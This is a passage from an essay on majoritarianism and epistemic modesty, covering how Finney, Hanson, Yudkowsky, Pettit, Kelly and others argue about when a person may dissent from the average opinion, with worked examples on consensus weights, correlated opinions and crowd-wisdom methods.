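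They would reach the same figure by repeatedly revising their credences. After one round, A holds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and B holds 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. After a second round, A holds about 0.73 and B about 0.64. The gap shrinks by 60% each round, and both credences approach 0.7.

Meta-majoritarianism handles the eye-color case well. Strangers know they are guessing, so they would give nearly all their weight to people who have met Finney. But it fails when the members of a group give weight only to each other or themselves. If nobody outside gives the group any weight, the group stays outside the consensus, and the equations no longer have a single solution. If outsiders give it even a little weight, the group determines the consensus. Suppose C joins A and B and gives all of C's weight to C, while A moves just 0.01 of weight from A to C. Each round of revision passes some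 influence to C, and none comes back, so C ends up with a consensus weight of 1.

A rule that everyone must give everyone else some minimum weight would prevent a complete takeover, but stubborn people could still gain influence by keeping most of their weight for themselves. If A, B and C must each give at least 0.01 to each of the others, and both A and B give C only that minimum, C can still get a third of the total weight by keeping 0.98 for itself.

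Hanson had reservations of his own. The simple model assumes that someone who is good at predicting rain is equally good at judging who else can predict rain. Lehrer and Wagner's extended model drops this assumption by allowing different weights at each level of evaluation, but Hanson thought the weights should also vary by topic and over time. He added that a weighted average of probabilities isn't the best way to combine the information behind them. He therefore thought the model made sense as a metaphor, if not literally. In his view, it meant that dissenters now have to explain why they rate their own reliability higher than people they respect do.

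### Religion as a test

Most people believe in a god, but Finney had no religion. *Multipolar disagreements (Hal's religious quandry)* quotes his justification, which was that Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists are each a minority, so he would be in a minority whichever religion he chose. He admitted he wasn't sure the conclusion followed.

No single religion has a majority of believers, and neither does atheism, so the post recommends spreading one's credence over the rival views in line with their support. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally reliable and their errors are uncorrelated, each view might get a probability proportional to its number of believers. Suppose 30% of people are Christian, 25% Muslim, 15% Hindu, 15% followers of other religions and 15% not religious. A majoritarian would be an agnostic with a credence of 0.85 that some existing religion is right,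 but no more than 0.3 in any one of them.

Nearly everyone would disagree with this agnostic, but the post defends the position as the one that minimises disagreement. Whether it does depends on how one measures disagreement. If 70% of experts are certain of A and 30% are certain of B, a credence of 0.7 in A minimises the average squared distance from their credences, but a credence of 1 in A minimises the average absolute distance.

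The assumption that errors are uncorrelated matters more. Most religious people have the religion of their parents, and if a thousand people believe something because they all heard it from the same source, they shouldn't count as a thousand separate votes. Suppose n people's errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Then averaging their opinions reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent people:

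n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the opinions of a billion people have a correlation of 0.1, together they count for about as much as ten independent opinions. The same reduction applies to unbelievers who learned their views from the same teachers and books.

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, examined the old argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, without defending it. He thought that a vote among everyone with an opinion was clearly a poor way to decide what to believe, because it ignores information about who is better placed to judge. But he also thought that people underestimate how much the less informed can add. In his example, one person sees seven black marbles in ten draws from an urn of black and white marbles, and another sees two in six different draws. Their estimates of the share of black marbles are 70% and 33%. The first person is better informed but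 should still move to the pooled figure of 9 out of 16, or about 56%. If twenty other people had each watched six draws of their own, the first person would have seen only 10 of the 130 draws.

Kelly held that agreement is evidence for a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation of the agreement. When ten people independently work out a sum and nine get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct. But if eight of those nine copied the other one, the copying explains why the answer is popular, whether or not it is correct. He considered this the best objection to the argument from common consent. He pointed out that the case for Islam would be no stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

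A defender can reply that relatively isolated groups also arrived at religious belief, and that many people keep their religion for years when they could have given it up. How much weight that persistence deserves depends on whether believers reconsider their faith or, like a schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam, never check it. Kelly left this unresolved. He also raised the objection, made by some people, that professed believers often behave much as atheists do, even at funerals, which would mean that fewer people believe in God than say they do. Kelly was inclined to think that most people do believe.

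So religion is a weaker objection to majoritarianism than critics hoped. Once correlated opinions count for less, the number of believers is only weak evidence about whether God exists. But to discount those opinions, a majoritarian has to know where people's beliefs came from.

### Can anyone pick a better crowd in advance?

Where people have track records, the choice of experts can be tested. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an early version of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the next estimates of the best few. It used 40 experimental datasets, with nearly 1,400 participants and 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices. It also used about 28,000 forecasts by economists of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009.

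The average of the top three to six judges was almost always more accurate than the single judge with the best record, and regularly more accurate than the average of a much larger crowd. Part of the reason is that most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges. If errors are independent, averaging five people's estimates removes 80% of the variance, so adding more people helps little and may bring in worse judges.

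Relying on the best judge is risky because past success is partly luck. Of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* panel, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* also supports selecting judges. In a study of 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events, a model that dropped people who made the group less accurate and weighted the rest beat an unweighted average.

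Still, these results apply to questions that come in series and soon have known answers. Without good records, someone selecting experts may fit the weights to noise. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that a simple majority vote avoids this because it has no weights to estimate, and that more elaborate methods have trouble beating it consistently. Experts can also copy one another. Until the 1960s, doctors routinely removed children's tonsils, often unnecessarily, partly because they had little information and imitated their colleagues.

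Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a method that doesn't need track records. They asked people for their own answer and how they expected others to answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. Suppose that when people are asked whether it is the capital, 60% say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no. They know or suspect that the capital is Harrisburg, but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%. Only 60% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

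The method works because people's predictions reflect their uncertainty about the answer. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Someone who isn't sure will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual vote will be at one end of that range, so the true answer will always get a larger share of the vote than predicted. This isn't guaranteed if people misjudge how others would vote in each case.

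The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks, with groups of 20 to 50 people, according to Nature Asia. MIT reported that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Most later applications have also involved factual questions. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* describes tests on future events as rare. The method is also hard to use when there are many possible answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that using it directly to rank items would require people to predict the popularity of every possible order. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways.

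According to PsyPost, Seung called the method democratic because nobody has to decide beforehand who the experts are, but also elitist because it tries to find them. That makes it a promising answer to the selection problem, though it needs an informed minority large enough to notice. In a room with ten of Finney's friends and forty strangers, "blue" could easily win. In a poll of all humanity, his friends would be too small a share to register in anyone's predictions. A majoritarian who used the method would sometimes have to reject the answer that most people gave.

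### The crowds that Pettit and Lewis would trust

Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, considered a much narrower crowd than Finney's. Its members are as intelligent, informed and impartial as the person consulting them, and each has reached a view without deferring to anyone. Pettit would defer to the majority of them on a question such as whether a car ran a red light. He relied on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one member if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. The majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 people has a 75% chance and a majority of 101 has a 98% chance.

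However, Pettit would not defer to a bare majority of the same people on a belief tied to many of a person's other beliefs, such as that abortion is wrong. Changing only that belief would leave it in conflict with the rest. Adopting the majority view on every connected question could lead to a contradiction. Suppose A accepts p but not q, B accepts both, and C accepts q but not p. Two of the three accept p, two accept q, and two deny that p and q are both true. A person can avoid the contradiction by starting with one question and adjusting the rest to fit, but the beliefs they end up with will depend on which question came first.

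Pettit thought it safer to defer only to large majorities. If 70% accept p and 70% accept q, at least 40% accept both, so at most 60% can deny that both are true. Any threshold above two thirds rules out a contradiction in this case. With ten connected claims instead of two, the threshold would have to be above 10/11, or about 91%, and few contested questions have majorities that large.

His argument is much weaker against averaging credences. If A, B and C are each certain of their views, the average credence is 2/3 in p, 2/3 in q and 1/3 in both being true, which is consistent. Finney uses "majority" and "average" interchangeably, but they are different methods, and averaging works better here.

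Gregory Lewis, in his 2017 defence of epistemic modesty, would defer to an idealised consensus of experts and give almost no special weight to the view he personally finds most persuasive. *Common sense as a prior* takes a similar position but presents it as rough practical guidelines. Lewis and Pettit would probably agree about the car, where the other bystanders are the experts. They disagree about someone who believes in intelligent design and learns that most equally informed people accept evolution. Pettit would not have that person change their mind just because they are outnumbered, whereas Lewis would have them defer to the biologists.

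## When may a person depart from the majority?

### The doctrine's own exception

Finney allowed people to depart from the majority for very strong reasons, and he needed that exception himself because most people reject his doctrine. He argued that people defer more than they admit, and that overconfidence would hardly make anyone a majoritarian. In the discussion of *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Yudkowsky objected that the second argument would justify far too many other departures. He considered Finney's reason for dismissing the majority's opinion, that most people are biased against majoritarianism, much weaker than the case against popular opinion on God or evolution. Anyone allowed to dissent about majoritarianism would therefore be allowed to dissent on those subjects too.

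Hanson replied that Finney was trying to go as far as he could without presuming to know more than other people. A majoritarian has to disagree with the majority about majoritarianism, but not about God. Yudkowsky answered that needing an exception doesn't make the reasoning behind it any better. Walking through a city helps someone draw an accurate map of it, but flipping coins doesn't, even if some approach to mapmaking requires it.

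Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. Hanson's reply shows that Finney kept his exceptions to a minimum, but not that this one is right. Hanson also admitted that the problem would be worse if the same doubt applied to a whole class of related topics. It probably does, since most people also have views about when to trust experts, tradition or their own reasoning, and a majoritarian has to decide whether to adopt those views too.

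Hanson had suggested earlier, in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, that most people may reject the doctrine only for themselves. This suggestion helps Finney more, because he would then need no exception to the doctrine, provided he counts himself as average. But Hanson was guessing what people would say and cited no survey.

### Two proofs against one

"Very strong reasons" also needs a criterion, as Nelson's wire dilemma shows. In the dilemma, there is one proof for cutting the red wire and two for cutting the blue. Under classical logic, it seems the first person should cut the red wire, since a valid proof settles the matter no matter how many people doubt it. But Nelson pointed out that at the moment of decision, people have only a memory of having had a proof.

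Some invented numbers show what the first person would need. Suppose each ally gets problems like this right 90% of the time, the three people make mistakes independently, and the wires were equally likely to begin with. If the first person's own success rate is s, the odds in favor of red are:

s / (1 − s) × (0.1 / 0.9)²

If s is also 0.9, the odds are 1 to 9, so red has a 10% chance of being right. Red is the better choice only if s is above 81/82, or about 98.8%, which means the first person must make mistakes less than an eighth as often as the allies do. But if one ally copied the other's proof, the two count as one, and any success rate above 90% is enough.

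The strength of the proof affects this calculation only through s, the rate at which proofs that look airtight to this person turn out to be right. So a good reason to dissent has to concern how reliable people are, or whether they made their mistakes independently. Nelson also noted that people usually know their own beliefs better than other people's. An ally may explain himself badly or even lie. That justifies giving reported opinions somewhat less weight, though the allies can discount the first person's report for the same reason.

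### Are both sides in the same position?

In December 2006, three months before Finney's post, Yudkowsky argued that one side of a dispute can know it is right even if the other side makes exactly the same claim. He first distinguished seeking accuracy from seeking agreement. Accurate maps of a city agree with one another, but someone can draw five matching maps at home with the curtains closed. Aumann's ideal reasoners reach agreement because each is trying to be accurate. It doesn't follow that people who try to agree will become accurate.

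Yudkowsky imagined a creationist who offers to settle their dispute by both adopting a credence of 50% in natural selection. Suppose Yudkowsky starts at 0.99 and the creationist at 0.01. Natural selection is true, so their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.9801, an average of about 0.49. If they both move to 0.5, the average falls to 0.25, but Yudkowsky's squared error becomes 2,500 times as large. He thought accepting would be altruistic toward the creationist. If he really considered creationism 50% likely, he would hold that credence without a deal.

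A defender of modesty can reply that neither person in the disagreement knows which of them is the fool, so both should take a deal that helps them on average. Yudkowsky answered that dreamers often believe they are awake, but a person who is awake would only become less accurate by doubting it. Similarly, he argued that a superintelligent machine shouldn't doubt its own abilities just because nearly everyone who had ever claimed superintelligence was a mental patient.

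Yudkowsky gave the everyday example of George, a customer of the phone company Verizon. Verizon quoted him 0.002 cents per kilobyte of data but charged him 0.002 dollars, a hundred times as much. George went through five levels of customer support without finding anyone who understood the difference. The floor manager pointed out that everyone George had spoken to had told him the same thing. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to suggest that George should therefore have doubted his arithmetic.

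This case is a better objection to the modesty argument than to majoritarianism, because a majoritarian would also count people outside Verizon. One reader observed that George could be modest and still conclude he was almost certainly right. Another noted that the staff all relied on the same computer display, so their opinions weren't independent.

Hanson didn't deny that one side can sometimes be obviously right. He asked how people can tell when they are in such a situation, since the impression alone is very unreliable and people get it far too often. Unless they have grounds for thinking that they make this mistake less than others do, they should blame the other side's folly less often than they feel inclined to. As for Verizon, he suspected that people retell the unusual cases and that the company is usually right when it disagrees with a customer. His 2008 rule likewise requires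 a better than average reason for thinking oneself better than average.

When Yudkowsky asked what procedure people should follow instead, Hanson said that a critic doesn't have to supply one. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its denial 0.9, a critic who doesn't know the right figures can still object that the two should add up to 1. The critic might suggest rescaling them to 0.25 and 0.75, just to show that a reasonable option exists. Hanson's recommendation that people who disagree move to a middle position had the same purpose.

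Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't fully explain when modesty fails. He used his own judgment in each case, knowing it might be biased in his favor, because he thought always being modest would be much worse.

### Where priors come from

Even people who share all their information and reason perfectly can disagree if they have different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that having different priors commits each of them to a strange belief about how they got their own.

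His example was two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Call them Carla and David, and suppose that Carla's prior probability for a finite universe is 0.8 and David's is 0.3. Now imagine Carla before she had any opinions, wondering which priors nature would give the two of them. Hanson called beliefs at this imaginary stage "pre-priors". He required them to fit a person's actual prior, so that learning who received which prior would lead Carla to exactly the probabilities she now holds. If she had learned that the priors went the other way round, she would have ended up with 0.3:

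P(finite, given that Carla gets 0.8 and David gets 0.3) = 0.8  
P(finite, given that Carla gets 0.3 and David gets 0.8) = 0.3

Carla must therefore believe that the universe is more likely to be finite if she, rather than David, gets the prior that favors a finite universe. But if their priors came from their genes, this makes no sense, because the shuffling of genes has nothing to do with the size of the universe. Swapping the priors would then leave the probability of a finite universe unchanged, which is possible only if Carla and David had the same prior.

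In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarised the strange belief as "my prior had special origins". He thought upbringing was no more likely than genes to provide special priors, since ordinary theories of culture give little reason to think that some children are better at choosing the most accurate attitudes to copy. If a person learned that an experimenter had given them their firm belief that fleas sing, they would presumably drop it. He saw an inherited tendency toward optimism in much the same way.

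*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an objection by Wei Dai, who imagines a programmer flipping a coin to decide whether a robot will start out believing that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to treat the programmer's coin flip as evidence about other coins, which it plainly isn't. Wei Dai complained that Hanson hadn't explained how anyone with such a prior should get to a better one. Hanson replied that he was adding one constraint on rational belief, and that it was too much to ask for a complete method for becoming rational all at once.

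That is a fair reply, but Hanson's argument favors having a common prior without showing that the average of people's existing priors is accurate, and this gap matters for majoritarianism. A reader imagined that everyone sets each of their priors at birth by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten, so the average is 0.35, and asked why anyone should switch from one arbitrary number to another. Someone answered that switching to the average reduces variance and leaves bias the same. That is correct, but when a claim is true, the expected squared error only falls from about 0.45 to 0.42.

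*The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic* proposes a different test, which lets everyone keep treating their own prior as special. A person asks a well-informed friend, "If I knew what you know, would I change my mind?" Nine times out of ten the friend admits the answer is no, but when the friend says yes, the person should adjust at once. The test is good for discovering hidden information, but it doesn't help with the bomb, because all three people would insist that anyone who understood their proof would agree with them.

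### Popular options and broken institutions

Two weeks after Finney's post, Yudkowsky gave a general reason to distrust popular views in *The Majority Is Always Wrong* (April 2007). He argued that options survive by being popular or good, and those that are neither soon disappear, so the most popular option may be the worst of those that remain. Suppose half of all options are good and half are popular, with no connection between the two. Once the bad unpopular options have disappeared, all the remaining unpopular options are good, but only half of the popular ones are.

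The argument works better for products than for opinions, because a company that sells a bad and unpopular computer goes out of business, while people who hold a bad and unpopular opinion suffer little for it. One reader noted that persecution can even hold a small religious sect together. Yudkowsky himself agreed with another reader that the hypothesis was only sometimes wrong.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky made a more careful case in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts two incompatible views of when people should think they can do something unusually well. He quoted Finney's sentence about the average opinion of humanity to illustrate the view he opposed. He argued that experts often work within institutions that reward them for things other than solving a particular person's problem, and that no individual can change the rules.

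In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson (2017) praised this part of the book and added examples. Drivers can often find a better route with a map than by following road signs, because officials place signs partly to placate residents who want less through traffic. Investment advisers too often recommend active investing over index funds. But both men thought it rather crazy to expect to be much more accurate than prices in a competitive financial market.

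Yudkowsky also told his readers that they could often pick the right side when experts disagree, if they could follow the arguments and saw strong signs of who was more trustworthy. Hanson thought that broken institutions didn't support this claim. Reasonable people could all agree that index funds beat most advisers, so the advisers' bad incentives don't explain why disagreement persists or show which experts are right when they disagree. To pick a side, a reader must be more "meta-rational" than the experts, which to Hanson meant better at aiming for accuracy and at understanding what disagreement implies about one's own reliability.

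To justify departing from the majority, Yudkowsky pointed to his study of probability and his practice at avoiding known biases. He said that around 10% of undergraduates don't show a given bias in laboratory tests, and he thought he could realistically aim to match them on overconfidence. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had no evidence that people with such training are more likely to choose the right side, or that the effect is large enough to justify the disagreements he defended. Being less overconfident than most undergraduates also doesn't make someone a better judge than the experts in a dispute.

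In the discussion of *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to the claims that experts do badly in a fairly large number of cases and that outsiders can reliably identify those cases. The second claim is much harder to establish. Suppose experts are wrong about 10 questions in 100, and an outsider spots 8 of those errors but also wrongly rejects 18 of the experts' 90 correct answers. The outsider then dissents 26 times and is right only 8 times, or about 31% of the time.

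Yudkowsky warned of this danger in *Living in an Inadequate World*. He wrote that a sloppy thinker will find broken institutions everywhere, and may dismiss what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken. That person would dissent on all 100 questions and be right about 10 of them.

Hanson allowed that people trying to make a big advance might do well to assume they are better than average within their own topic, since they have to get used to questioning the standard account. This gives a scientist a reason to work on an unpopular theory without giving any reason to think it is true. In 2006 Yudkowsky had complained about scientists who accepted the modesty argument but carried on exactly as before, on the grounds that science benefits when people pursue their own hypotheses. He argued that their plans should have changed if they had really come to think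 their theories were probably wrong.

### What breaks people's thinking?

After rereading Yudkowsky's book, Hanson (2022) took what he called a mixed position in *On Disagreement, Again*. He still held that a rational person shouldn't consistently disagree with an average of everyone's opinions, weighted for knowledge, intelligence and so on. But he also found some disagreements reasonable. For example, when his wife wakes him to tell him he is snoring, he often denies it, half asleep. She can comfortably disagree with him because she is awake and knows that he barely is.

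Hanson concluded that someone whose expertise is similar to other people's can justify disagreeing with a consensus only by identifying something about the topic that severely impairs most people's thinking about it. Examples are sleep and a strong social desirability bias, the tendency to believe what other people will reward. A few weak clues aren't enough. In 2008 he had asked dissenters to show that their own beliefs had unusually good causes, and now he also required them to show what had gone wrong with everyone else's. In the wire dilemma, the first person would have to show that something about the problem had reduced the allies to guessing. The allies' success rates would then be 50%, so their two votes would not affect the odds, and the first person could rely on their own proof.

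When George disputed his phone bill, he asked whether there was a difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents, and an employee said no. Anyone can check that this is an error, and the whole dispute depended on it. The staff also had a motive not to understand him, because they would have had to admit an expensive mistake. That is weaker evidence, since every customer with a disputed bill can say the same, including the many who are wrong. Under Hanson's criterion, George may keep his opinion, while a customer who can point only to the company's motive should defer.

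The criterion is much less useful when people disagree about whose thinking is faulty. Hanson applied it to belief in God, which he attributed largely to social rewards. But the accomplished intellectuals whose atheism he cited may also be rewarded for their view.

Even a badly broken consensus justifies less dissent than it may seem to. If most people would affirm a claim whether or not it was true, their agreement is not evidence either way. Hanson thought that alien spacecraft were a more likely explanation of UFOs than prestigious people admit, but could still be pretty unlikely. He criticised self-described freethinkers who accept a large share of the unpopular ideas they meet. He suggested that people who think they have passed tests of rationality that others fail should check whether they reliably defer to those who pass even more of the same tests, because if they don't, they are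 probably just stubborn.

Hanson also allowed some disagreement from specialists who know nearly as much about a topic as anyone alive but have no credentials to prove it. They can feel freer to disagree with the majority if being right wouldn't quickly bring anyone money or status, because anyone who had found the answer earlier would have had little to gain and no easy way to persuade the world.

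The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has since defended a much broader right to dissent in *Against Modesty's Bailey*. He accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but thinks they can stop being evidence once a person has thought enough about the question and why others believe what they do. Indeed, if Carla already knows everything that David's conclusion rests on, learning his conclusion tells her nothing more about the world. But unless she can be sure that she has made no mistake, his disagreement is still a reason to check her work.

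Mowshowitz lists ten reasons for rejecting a consensus, including information cascades, social desirability bias and having checked the experts' reasoning and found it bad. The last is a far weaker reason than any Hanson would accept, since all three people in the room with the bomb could give it. Mowshowitz does rule out treating disagreement itself as proof that the other side is less competent, and he recommends judging people partly by their record of testable predictions. His main example is Yudkowsky's refusal to defer to forecasters who expected human-level AI around 2050. Many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, which counts in favor of Yudkowsky's judgment on that subject but doesn't show how often people who refuse to defer are right.

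*Mike Huemer on disagreement*, a page on Overcoming Bias, recommends betting as a check on one's confidence. People who think about how much they would stake, and at what odds, suddenly notice many ways they might be wrong. If they lose, they also learn which topics they are bad at. Betting doesn't work for most philosophical disputes, though, because nobody finds out who was right.
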